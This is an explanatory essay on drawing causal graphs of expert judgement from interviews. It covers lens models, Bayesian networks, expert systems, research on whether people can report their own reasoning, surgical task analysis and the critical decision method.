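# Building causal models of expert judgement from structured interviews

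## What a causal model of a judgement is

A causal model of expert judgement is a diagram of what influences an expert's verdict. It consists of variables, such as the things a doctor notices or a grant reviewer reads, and arrows from each variable to those it affects. People who build such models usually start with interviews, because experts seldom have a written account of how they decide. The method draws on the psychology of judgement, in which researchers have studied since the 1950s how clinicians combine information, and on knowledge engineering, the branch of artificial intelligence in which people try to encode specialists' knowledge in computer programs. Its notation comes from causal modelling, which has roots in the statistics of the 1920s.

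### Judgement tasks, cues and tacit knowledge

In a judgement task, a person weighs several pieces of information and gives a verdict, score or diagnosis. A cue is a piece of information about the case that may affect the verdict. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of physicians assessing how severe a disease is, investors judging stocks and personnel staff rating job candidates. In each case the person cannot directly observe what they are judging and has to infer it from cues, which are fallible and often correlated.

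The lens model is a psychologists' picture of how a judgement relates to the thing judged. The cues stand in the middle, with links to the thing judged on one side and to the judgement on the other. In 1955 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond used the model to study ten clinical psychologists, who each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between the estimates and scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Because Hammond had both the estimates and the test scores, it was possible to examine separately how strongly each cue related to IQ and to the psychologists' estimates, which can differ.

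Hammond worked from the psychologists' estimates. Asking experts how they reach a verdict is harder, because much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it but cannot fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist cannot say how he keeps upright, and most people cannot list the features by which they recognise a familiar face. Polanyi put medical diagnosis in the same class. A textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside.

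Polanyi thought such knowledge could be made partly explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, but he thought they always leave something out, because a learner who has mastered the separate acts must still discover how to coordinate them. Elicitation, which means drawing knowledge out of a person with planned questions or tasks, is an attempt at something similar for judgement. How well experts can report their own reasoning is disputed, and a graph built from interviews is first of all a record of what they report.

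### Three reviewers and a shortlist

Suppose a research funder asks three reviewers to score proposals and shortlists those with high scores. Four variables come up in the interviews. Track record (T) is the applicants' past achievements as shown in the application. Judged feasibility (F) is how likely the reviewer thinks the plan is to work. Judged novelty (N) is how new the reviewer thinks the idea is. The score (S) is the verdict.

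T is a cue on the page, which anyone can read and a researcher could alter. F and N are opinions the reviewer forms while deciding on the score. An interviewer who speaks to each reviewer separately gets three different graphs.

| Reviewer | Arrows | A plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T→F, F→S, N→S | A good record makes the plan look feasible. Feasibility and novelty both count towards the score. |
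| 2 | T→S, F→S, N→F | A good record counts in its own right, and so does feasibility. Novelty matters because new ideas look harder to carry out. |
| 3 | T→F, F→N, N→S | A good record makes the plan look feasible. An idea that could not work does not count as new, and novelty alone sets the score. |

### What an arrow means

Each row of the table is a causal graph, a set of variables joined by arrows in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second even when everything else in the graph stays fixed.

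According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow from X to Y requires only that changing X makes a difference to Y for at least one setting of the other variables. In the encyclopedia's example of a gas grill, turning up the gas raises the flame only if someone has pressed the igniter, but the arrow from gas to flame is still correct. Similarly, if Reviewer 1 counts novelty only once the plan looks feasible, N→S still belongs in the graph.

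"Hold fixed" here means setting the variable from outside, not comparing cases that happen to differ in it. Proposals from famous laboratories may score better than others because they are also better written, so a comparison of past scores would mix the effect of reputation with that of writing quality. Swapping one CV for another in an otherwise identical proposal would separate the two effects.

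Applied to the reviewers' scores, the test gives this:

| Change only this | Reviewer 1's score | Reviewer 2's score | Reviewer 3's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | stays | can change | stays |
| Judged feasibility | can change | can change | stays |
| Judged novelty | can change | stays | can change |

No two columns are the same. Yet each of the three variables can change every reviewer's score, directly or indirectly, if the other variables are free to respond. If a funder gave the reviewers a checklist and asked which of the three mattered to them, every reviewer would tick all three, and the funder would conclude that they agreed. A graph is needed to show that they disagree about the causal paths from the variables to the score.

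The test is easier to run on some rows than on others. Swapping a CV is easy, but to hold judged feasibility fixed, a researcher would have to do something like tell the reviewer that an independent engineer has checked the plan and found it sound, and the reviewer would have to believe it.

Whether an influence counts as direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If the interviewer had never asked Reviewer 1 about feasibility, T→S would have been the right arrow to draw, since no other variable in the graph would carry the influence of track record. A missing arrow is also a claim. Reviewer 2's graph has no arrow from N to S, which means that novelty has no effect on S once feasibility and track record are held fixed. By the encyclopedia's convention, a plain graph of this kind also assumes that no common cause of its variables has been left out. If clear writing makes a proposal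 look both more feasible and more novel to Reviewer 1, then the four variables are not enough.

### Adding probabilities

A causal graph shows which variables depend on which, but not by how much. A Bayesian network adds this information by giving each variable in a causal graph, or another loop-free graph, a table of its probabilities given its direct parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2024) stress in *Causal knowledge engineering* that an arrow in a Bayesian network need only stand for a statistical relationship, while an arrow in a causal Bayesian network stands for a process in the real world.

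Suppose that every variable in Reviewer 1's graph is either high or low. The probability of any combination is then a product with one factor for each variable:

P(T, N, F, S) = P(T) × P(N) × P(F | T) × P(S | F, N)

The bar means "given". The tables need eight numbers in all: one for T, one for N, two for F (one for each value of T) and four for S. Without the graph, four two-valued variables would need fifteen. Here are invented numbers for the largest table.

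| Judged feasibility | Judged novelty | Probability of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.90 |
| high | low | 0.50 |
| low | high | 0.30 |
| low | low | 0.05 |

Suppose Reviewer 1 finds a plan feasible with probability 0.8 when the team's track record is strong and 0.4 when it is weak. A proposal that the reviewer finds novel then gets a high score with probability 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78 if the track record is strong, and 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.54 if it is weak. A strong track record raises that probability by 24 percentage points, entirely by making the reviewer more likely to find the plan feasible. If the reviewer has already judged the plan feasible, the probability of a high score is 0.90 for either team.

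The model uses probabilities to describe what one person does with a file because people are not perfectly consistent. As Kaufmann and colleagues note, a person who sees the same cues twice often gives two different judgements, and two people who see the same cues differ as well. The probabilities in the tables also account for anything the graph leaves out, such as the clarity of the writing or the reviewer's mood.

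### Workflow, judgement and subject matter

A reviewer explaining how she decides might say three things that each belong in a different diagram: "I start with the applicants' publications. Good teams usually deliver. If I doubt the plan, I mark it down."

"I start with the applicants' publications" describes the workflow, the order in which an expert takes the steps of an assessment. An arrow in a workflow diagram means "and then". The diagram can contain loops, since reviewers go back and reread, and its arrows don't imply influence. A reviewer may always read the CV first and never let it affect the score. Reviewer 3's graph, T→F→N→S, is a little suspicious because it is a single chain. An interviewer would produce the same chain by writing down the order in which a reviewer fills in a form and mistaking that order for causation.

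Sometimes the order of steps does have causal consequences. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that doctors refer patients with a skin lesion for biopsy only if a first examination raises suspicion. The early judgement therefore determines whether later evidence exists. In such cases, the early judgement should be a variable in the causal graph, with an arrow to whatever it affects.

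"Good teams usually deliver" is a belief about research projects, so it belongs in a model of the subject matter, which is a causal graph of how the expert believes the thing being judged works. Mascaro and colleagues built such models with medical experts in 2020, when little was known about COVID-19. In a typical chain, infection with the virus leads to virus in the blood, which leads to direct injury. These arrows describe what happens in patients' bodies, and they are right or wrong whether or not a doctor examines the patient.

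A causal model of a judgement is a graph of what moves the expert's verdict. "If I doubt the plan, I mark it down" belongs in this model because it describes the reviewer. The graph can be accurate even where the expert is mistaken about the world. In a review of research on experts, *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, Bolger (1995) reports a study in which expert soil judges, when sorting samples, referred to materials that were irrelevant to the distinction they were trying to draw. If those materials moved their verdicts, a model of their judgement needs an arrow that a model of the soil would omit. Bolger suggests that the materials do matter in other tasks the judges often perform, and that the judges checked them to rule things out or from habit. The model would still need the arrow if he is right. Another study in the review found that court judges based their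 sentences on only a few of the considerations available to them, which may be the opposite error.

### Which way the arrows run in diagnosis

Diagnosis is a good test of the distinction because the arrows seem to reverse. A model of the disease has an arrow from the disease to the symptom it causes, while a model of the doctor's judgement has an arrow from the observed symptom to the doctor's verdict.

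Castro and colleagues met the problem in machine learning, where programs learn to label medical images. They use photographs of skin lesions as an example. If the label comes from a biopsy, it stands for the disease, which is a cause of how the lesion looks. If a doctor assigned the label by eye, as "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", the image causes the label. To tell which case applies, they suggest imagining that somebody had digitally edited the picture before it was labelled, and asking whether the label could have come out differently. The edit could have changed the doctor's label but not the biopsy result.

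Melanoma affects how the lesion looks, which in turn affects the doctor's diagnosis. The causal direction only seems to reverse because the word "melanoma" is used for both the disease and the diagnosis. These are two variables, and a model that gives them the same name will contain either a loop or a mistake. This confusion can easily arise in interviews, since a physician who says that swollen ankles "mean" heart failure could be referring to either the disease or the diagnosis.

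The check is also limited, because drawing the graph correctly requires knowing what information the expert had. Castro and colleagues give the example of a radiology report, which seems to be based only on the image. The radiologist may also have used blood tests, and perhaps relied on them more than on the image.

The builders of early diagnostic programs stored knowledge as rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis", because the programs would have to reason in that direction. Shachter and Heckerman (1986), in *A Backwards View for Assessment*, argued that this was the wrong direction in which to question an expert. Their example has two diseases that arise independently. Congestive heart failure often leads to an enlarged heart and to fluid in the ankles. Nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disease, often leads to protein in the urine and also to fluid in the ankles. When the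 graph is drawn from cause to effect, it is small and each arrow is easy to think about. Drawn from evidence to disease, it is more complicated, because the two diseases are no longer independent once the ankles are known to be swollen. Evidence of kidney disease would then account for the swelling and make heart failure less likely. Shachter and Heckerman advised asking the expert how likely the effects are given their causes, then using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing conditional probabilities, to work out how likely the causes are given the effects. They repeated in *Thinking Backward for Knowledge Acquisition* (1987) that experts usually find the causal direction simpler. The extra complexity of the reversed graph follows from the mathematics, but the 1986 paper relies on a single study of medical reasoning for its claim about what people find easy.

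The graph that comes out of Bayes' theorem gives the conclusion that follows from the evidence if the model of the disease is right. It is still not a model of the doctor's judgement, because the doctor may reach a different conclusion, including through habits that no theorem would produce. Shachter and Heckerman's advice works as it stands for building a good diagnostic program, but anyone who wants to know how doctors diagnose has to ask them about their verdicts or observe the verdicts they give.

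Lawyers use another kind of diagram that is easy to confuse with both. Schum's *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (1999) describes the charts that the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore devised in 1913, in which arrows run upward from items of evidence to the point a lawyer has to prove. An arrow in these charts means "is a reason to believe", and Schum insists that relevance is not causation. For example, Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane charted 395 items of evidence on Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts court convicted of murder in 1921. Of these items, 169 date from after the trial, so they could not have influenced the jury, even though they may bear on whether the two men were guilty.

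### The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s

The practice of interviewing experts to build an explicit model comes largely from expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions, usually with if-then rules. Building these programs created the job of knowledge engineer, which Edward Feigenbaum describes in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). A knowledge engineer works intensively with an expert, extracts what the expert knows about the field, and organises it so that a program can use it. Feigenbaum thought that a program's power came mainly from this specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its methods of inference. Much of the knowledge was private to the expert, who was willing to share it but unable to. Feigenbaum wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing".

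One of Feigenbaum's cases is PUFF, a program that interpreted lung-function tests at a hospital in San Francisco. The engineers and a lung physiologist went through 100 cases, chosen to cover the range of diseases, and drew out 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. One rule combines four findings, including airway obstruction that is at least mild and a lung volume at least 10 per cent above the predicted value, and concludes with a strength of 0.9 that the patient's obstruction is of the emphysema type. As rules emerged, the engineers put them into the program and ran more cases. The physiologist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps, inconsistencies and wrong diagnoses that the existing rules produced, and worked with the engineers to fix most of them.

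All this took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, or almost an hour per rule, and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time. Feigenbaum reported these figures as surprisingly low. This was partly because the team reused the reasoning program from MYCIN, an earlier system for infectious diseases, so most of the remaining work was getting the knowledge. On 150 new cases, PUFF and the expert agreed between about 90 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the team defined a match. The test compared PUFF with the expert's own reading of each case, so it shows that the rules captured the expert's judgement but not whether the expert was right about the patients.

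Other builders found the interviews harder. A later textbook chapter, *Learning Linear Causal Models*, calls the difficulty of extracting knowledge from people the "knowledge bottleneck" and traces the idea to Feigenbaum. The problem outlasted if-then rules, since knowledge engineers who build causal Bayesian networks today still depend on experts wherever data are scarce. They now keep a variable dictionary, a written record of what each variable and arrow means and who or what supports it. This is the natural place to state whether "heart failure" is a condition of the patient or an opinion of the doctor.

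### What people want such models for

PUFF was built for automation, which is still one reason to make a judgement explicit. Another is training. Feigenbaum compared the medical internship to a guild apprenticeship, where a novice learns from a master what the books leave out. If Polanyi is right about the knack, a graph cannot replace the apprenticeship, but a new reviewer can learn from it at the outset that track record is supposed to count only as evidence of feasibility.

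An auditor might also want to check that last condition. A funder with a rule against rewarding reputation for its own sake could accept Reviewer 1's graph but would have to object to Reviewer 2's, where track record directly affects the score. The two reviewers might give the same proposal the same mark, and nobody could tell from the marks alone which of them had broken the rule.

The case for consistency rests on an old finding from studies that compare experts with simple formulas fitted to their own past judgements. According to Bolger, the formula usually does better than the expert because it uses the same cues with the same weights every time, though in many of these studies the margin is small. The expert keeps an advantage when something rare and decisive happens. The standard example is a broken leg, which spoils any forecast of a person's movements based on their habits.

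Which graph the builders have drawn matters most when the judgement is automated. Castro and colleagues remark that a program trained on radiologists' hand-drawn tumour outlines learns to reproduce how radiologists draw, not the true shape of the tumour. A program built from a faithful model of the soil judges would likewise keep using the irrelevant materials, faster and for longer than the judges could. Bolger advised knowledge engineers to find out first where experts are weak, for instance in weighing many cues or in complicated reasoning with probabilities, and to support or replace the expert's judgement there instead of copying it.

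## Whether experts can say how they judge

Anyone who draws a graph of an expert's judgement from an interview relies on an argument with four premises:

1. The expert has a stable way of judging.
2. The expert has access to it, meaning that she can tell which cues moved her verdict and how.
3. She can put it into words.
4. The interviewer records what she says faithfully.

If all four conditions hold, the graph describes how the expert judges. They don't have to hold perfectly, but each failure causes a different error. If the expert has no stable way of judging, the graph describes only how she judged on one occasion. If she doesn't know how she judges, she describes how she thinks people like her decide. If she can't put part of her judgement into words, the graph is missing variables. If the interviewer is careless, the graph includes arrows she never mentioned.

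### Judging the same case twice

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts whose task was close to that of the three grant reviewers. Three of the nine were researchers in language processing and six worked in the IT industry. They scored business proposals that computer systems had generated from patents, on six qualities including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. About three months later they scored some of the proposals again. Of the new scores, 37.5 per cent were unchanged, 37.5 per cent were one point higher and 25 per cent were one point lower. The paper does not give the number of scores compared, and these percentages are consistent with as few as eight.

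A reviewer's scores can change even if her way of judging is stable. In the invented table for Reviewer 1, a proposal that she finds feasible but not novel gets a high score with probability 0.50. If she scored it twice without remembering her first score, the two scores would disagree half the time, even though the graph and the probabilities were the same both times. A general drift towards leniency would change the probabilities but not the arrows in the graph.

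A causal graph requires only that the influences be stable. They would not be stable if novelty affected a reviewer's scores in spring but not in summer. To check this, a researcher would have to compare how the scores depend on the cues in each round, which takes many more cases than a quick re-scoring provides.

### Shoppers, job applicants and plausible reasons

The best-known argument that people lack access to how they judge comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When interviewers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it could have made a difference when asked directly. A causal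 graph built from these answers would have had no arrow from position to choice, the one arrow that clearly belonged in it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a decision by working out what could plausibly have led to it, using general theories they share with the people around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. If that is right, someone who was not there should be able to give the same explanation.

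Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant in four ways and then said how far each factor had influenced each rating. Because the researchers had varied the factors, they could calculate the actual effects. Observers who saw no file guessed how such factors would influence such ratings.

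| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers correctly identified what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers could guess this too, and their guesses correlated with the actual effects at 0.98. For the other ratings, the readers' accounts were almost no guide to the actual effects, yet they still resembled the observers' guesses. Each correlation rests on just five factors, so the exact values mean little. But the agreement between readers and observers is hard to explain if the readers were drawing on private knowledge.

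In another of the experiments, people reported an influence backwards, which is a particular problem for anyone drawing causal arrows from interviews. Students watched a filmed interview with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both films, yet most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students denied that disliking him had affected their opinion of his accent. They said that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him. A grant reviewer could likewise dislike a proposal from the first page, find the plan infeasible as a result, and tell an interviewer in good faith that the infeasible plan lowered the score. The interviewer would then draw F→S, although the bad first impression had lowered both F and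 S.

Nisbett and Wilson quote Polanyi's claim that we can know more than we can tell, and add that we sometimes tell more than we can know. The second problem is worse for anyone building a causal graph, because later questions may uncover a reason the expert couldn't state at first, but a reason she has made up without realising it looks like any other arrow in the graph.

It is less clear how much of this applies to experts. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, though they were no better than their participants at predicting which factors would matter. They acknowledged that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Their theory also implies that people will be accurate when they have been trained in what ought to influence a judgement, and they found some support for this in earlier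 studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Researchers had asked these experts how heavily they relied on each cue and compared the answers with weights calculated from their judgements. An earlier review had stressed the "serious discrepancies" between the two, but Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost every study had found some correspondence.

They gave the experts little credit for stating roughly the right weights, because a stockbroker who remembers his training could do that before seeing a single stock. They suggested also asking him what weights another broker uses. If that answer predicts his own judgements as well as his account of his own weights does, his account has added nothing.

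This check would add one question to an interview with a reviewer. If Reviewer 1 describes the same graph for reviewers in general as for herself, she may be reciting the funder's guidance. The graph could still be right, since she may well follow the guidance, but the interview would be poor evidence that she does.

### Thoughts spoken during the task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that the reliability of people's reports depends on what was in their memory when they were asked. People can name the few items they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. Some of these items pass into long-term memory, and people can retrieve some of those later. If people never attended to something, it is in neither store, and they can only infer an answer when asked about it.

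It follows that people are most reliable when they think aloud during the task. They are fairly reliable when they recall a particular case immediately after finishing it. They are least reliable when they give reasons or describe their general method afterwards, because they can answer from ideas about how people should do such a task. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people stated a rule before sorting each card. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would.

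According to Ericsson and Simon, much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from questions that nobody could have answered from memory. In one experiment, an interviewer told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why they thought that was. They could not remember the answer because they had never compared themselves with anyone while taking the shocks.

The two sides interpret a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier differently. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and made it into a pendulum. Only about a third mentioned the hint when he questioned them persistently, and Nisbett and Wilson suspected that even these people were guessing. Ericsson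 and Simon noticed that everybody who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report the hint. Those who didn't mention it had experienced the idea as arriving all at once, so they may have had no intermediate thought to remember.

Ericsson and Simon, however, are hardly more encouraging about practised experts. With practice, the steps of a task become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory, so a novice may be able to report steps that an expert cannot. Chess grandmasters who think aloud tend to leave out the information that led them straight to a move. The stocking shoppers would probably not have mentioned position either if they had talked while choosing. Omitting it would be better than denying it, but the causal model would still lack an arrow from position to choice.

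Thinking aloud is therefore better evidence that an arrow belongs in the model than that it doesn't, because an expert's silence about a variable cannot show that it has no direct effect. For example, a famous name may sway Reviewer 1 directly even if she never mentions it.

Asking experts to explain their judgements during the task may also change those judgements. Ericsson and Simon describe an unpublished study in which psychologists made two series of clinical judgements. In the second series, some of them had to talk as they worked and answer questions whenever the experimenter wanted more explanation. Formulas fitted to one series predicted the other less well for these psychologists than for those who worked silently both times, which suggests that explaining changed how much weight they gave each cue. Those who talked also took two or three times as long. An interviewer who wants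 reasons therefore has to choose between disturbing the judgement and hearing a reconstruction of it afterwards. Many interview techniques compromise by asking about one remembered case at a time.

People seem better able to say how they judge when the cues are laid out in front of them. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes. The participants then said how much each attribute had counted. Their answers correlated with weights estimated from their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. The study also made the comparison with observers that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for, and found the opposite of what they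 had argued. Paid observers who saw all of a participant's choices guessed the weights less accurately than the participant did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

People were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent picked out the right method, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that interviewers should put more trust in an expert's account of which cues matter than in her account of how they work together. But the participants were members of the public choosing what they liked, from a list, after the researchers had told them to watch how they chose. A grant reviewer with an application form is in a fairly similar position, unlike a doctor who thinks that a patient "looks ill".

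### What surgeons leave out

Ericsson and Simon review a 1970s experiment that tested how much people lose when they put their knowledge into words. People learned to sort items and wrote down the rule they were using. A week later they sorted the items again from their own written rule, and strangers sorted them from the same rule. All the sortings were broadly alike, but people's second sortings agreed more closely with the strangers' than with their own first ones. They had evidently known something in the first session that they had not written down.

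Researchers in surgical education have tried to measure such losses among experts using cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews that bring out the decisions behind a skilled performance. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a study at the University of Southern California, where researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open the airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the same experts and compared the films and interviews with a list of 46 steps.

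| Kind of step | Number on the list | Left out while teaching, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The experts explained how to carry out an action only 13 per cent of the time. When they first described the operation without help, they covered an average of 20 of the 46 steps, or 44 per cent. In the structured part of the interview, the interviewer's questions raised the average to 31 steps, or 66 per cent.

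These percentages depend on the list, which the researchers called a "gold standard". They interviewed three more surgeons by the same method to help draw up the list, so it too consists of what surgeons say. It would not include a step that no surgeon could put into words, in which case the experts left out more than the percentages suggest. They may also have left out less, because a surgeon who never takes a step that another considers essential is describing his own practice accurately when he doesn't mention it.

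An earlier study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, has the same weakness in a stronger form. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons thinking aloud as they taught, and told them to be as thorough as possible. They then compared what the surgeons said with checklists made from interviews with the same three. The most thorough surgeon explained how to do 50 per cent of the essential steps and mentioned 43 per cent of the decision points. The other two explained 30 and 26 per cent of the steps, and mentioned 25 and 38 per cent of the decision points. If the three work differently, a checklist that pools their accounts will make each of them seem to forget steps that only the others use. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that there was no established standard and that other experts might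 have produced different results.

The concern about lost decisions is common in this field, and it also motivated *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012). The study compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe how they insert a shunt into the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. One was unaided recall.

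For a causal graph, the missing decisions matter more than the missing actions. Most of the steps on these lists are part of the workflow, and a surgeon who forgets to mention lubricating the scope has not left out a cause of any verdict. The decision points are closer to what a graph needs, and the surgeons did poorly on them in both studies. However, the airway list has only five decisions, so each one changes the score by 20 percentage points. The safest conclusion is that an expert's unprompted account is likely to have large gaps, and that good questions will fill some of them.

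### Stated criteria and a model's predictions

If experts could state their criteria fully, someone else should be able to predict their scores from them. Lin and colleagues tried this with a language model. After the nine experts had scored their proposals, they filled in a questionnaire about their professional background, their criteria for each of the six qualities, and their reasons for scoring some example proposals as they did. The researchers added these answers to the model with AlphaEdit, a technique designed to correct stored facts by changing selected numbers inside a model.

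Given only an expert's background, the edited model exactly matched between 20 and 39 per cent of that expert's scores. Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, raised it for one and made no difference for the other. Adding both the criteria and the reasons also lowered it for seven. The largest falls were about 13 percentage points. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' scores depended on tacit knowledge that the criteria did not capture. They add that the experts wrote the criteria after scoring and so may have been rationalising, which would be consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's work.

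A weak model could equally explain the result. It was a small 2024 model with eight billion parameters, and the researchers tried only one editing method, as they acknowledge. Before any editing, it matched about 1 per cent of the scores for innovativeness. Blind guessing on a ten-point scale would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the model was probably using the scale quite differently from the experts. If it could not connect its own reading of a proposal to their scores, better criteria would have helped it little. Exact agreement is also a severe test, because the experts matched their own earlier scores only 37.5 per cent of the time when they re-scored.

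One comparison does favour the tacit-knowledge reading. When the researchers left the model unedited and put a few proposals with the expert's actual scores into its instructions, accuracy rose for all nine experts. So the model could learn something about each expert from examples, though explanations seldom helped. But the researchers put the examples in the instructions and used AlphaEdit to add the explanations, so the difference in method may explain the result. A better test would be to put the criteria into the instructions of a much stronger model, then swap them between experts. If one expert's criteria predicted another's scores as well as they predicted her own, they would contain little that was specific to her.

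The study is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge and even weaker evidence against causal graphs, because an expert can be right about which factors affect her scores without being able to say how she assesses them. Suppose one of the nine says that she gives higher scores when the market is large. Even if this is true and the arrow from judged market size to score is correct, a model that cannot estimate the market as she does will mispredict her scores. The tacit part of her skill lies in judging the market's size, and a graph can treat that judgement as a single variable. Such a graph is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether reputation affects the score directly, but not for someone who wants to automate the scoring.

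### What the interviewer adds

Even a complete and truthful account has to be interpreted by the interviewer. In the colonoscopy study, one investigator interviewed the surgeons and transcribed the recordings, and Sullivan and colleagues did not check whether a second analyst would have coded the interviews the same way. Their figures for what the surgeons left out therefore depend partly on one person's idea of what counts as a step.

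The wording of a question can distort the model as much as the coding of the answers. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways to find out whether someone solving a problem had a particular intermediate goal. If the experimenter names the goal and the person agrees that she used it, the evidence is weak, since she could say yes without remembering anything. The evidence is stronger if she names the goal herself when asked whether she had any, and strongest if she mentions it without being asked. In the grant example, asking "Did the team's record make the plan look more feasible?" could lead Reviewer 1 to accept an arrow that the interviewer already had in mind. If she says while reading that this team has built such a device before, so the schedule is probably realistic, she has supplied T→F herself.

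Without prompting, the airway surgeons described fewer than half of the steps, so interviewers cannot just stop prompting. Prompting added 11 steps to their accounts, but the total does not show which steps the surgeons remembered and which they agreed to because the steps sounded right. The interviewer can preserve this distinction in the variable dictionary by noting beside each arrow the question that produced it, or that the expert brought it up unasked.

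## Interview questions that bring out cues and dependencies

An interviewer has to draw out more than an expert volunteers, without suggesting the answers. Psychologists have developed sets of questions for this, mostly by studying firefighters, clinicians and military officers. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) distinguishes interviews from contrived tasks, which reveal an expert's reasoning without necessarily asking her about it. Interviews about real cases supply most of the variables for a causal graph, but the interviewer usually also needs imaginary cases to find out how the variables are connected.

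### The critical decision method

Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor published the critical decision method in 1989, after several years of studying officers who command crews at fires. They based it loosely on the critical incident technique of the 1950s. Brown, Power and Gore (2024) explain in *Cognitive Task Analysis* that the older technique describes what people did in an incident, while the newer methods use the incident to find out how they were thinking. Klein and MacGregor (1988) set out the procedure and the interview guide in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army. An interview takes about two hours and goes over a single incident several times.

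The interviewer first asks for an incident, usually from the last three months, in which experience mattered and a less experienced officer might have failed. Mistakes are especially informative. Klein and MacGregor thought that officers remembered such incidents well even after a year. But by then the officers had often discussed them with others, which could also have changed what they remembered.

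The officer then tells the whole story from the moment of the alarm, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible. One fire chief described a tanker full of jet fuel that had overturned and caught fire on a motorway ramp in the morning rush hour. On the way, he saw black smoke some distance from the address the dispatcher had given, and drove towards the smoke. When he arrived, he saw that the tank had split along its length and felt relieved, because an explosion was less likely than if it had broken in half. He asked the injured driver what the truck was carrying, then radioed for a unit that could spray foam.

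Next, the interviewer and the officer build a timeline of the incident, including the cues available at each point. The order of events matters more than exact times. Building the timeline exposes gaps and contradictions in the story and helps the officer remember more.

The interviewer uses the timeline to find the decision points, which are moments when another officer might have acted differently, even if this one never considered it. The chief's call for foam would count. The interviewer then goes back to each decision point with prepared probes. The table gives shortened versions of some probes, with invented equivalents for a grant reviewer.

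| Subject | Probe for a fire officer | Probe for a grant reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What information did you have, and how did you get it? | What were you reading when you changed your mind? |
| Typicality | Have you seen or trained for this kind of incident before? | What kind of proposal was this, and what was unusual about it? |
| Options | What else did you consider, and why did you choose this? | Which other scores did you consider? |
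| Experience | What might a less experienced officer have done? | What might a first-time reviewer have missed? |
| What if | What would have happened if you had not acted? | What would you have done if that page had been missing? |

The probe about options does not suit every decision. Klein and MacGregor believed that experienced officers seldom compare options, and instead recognise a situation as typical, think of the usual response, and carry it out unless they foresee a problem. An officer who decided this way has no rejected options to report and may invent some to be helpful. Interviewers also found it particularly hard to obtain the cues behind such decisions. It was easier when the officer had time to deliberate, so a reviewer who spends an afternoon on a proposal should be able to say more about their cues than a fire chief.

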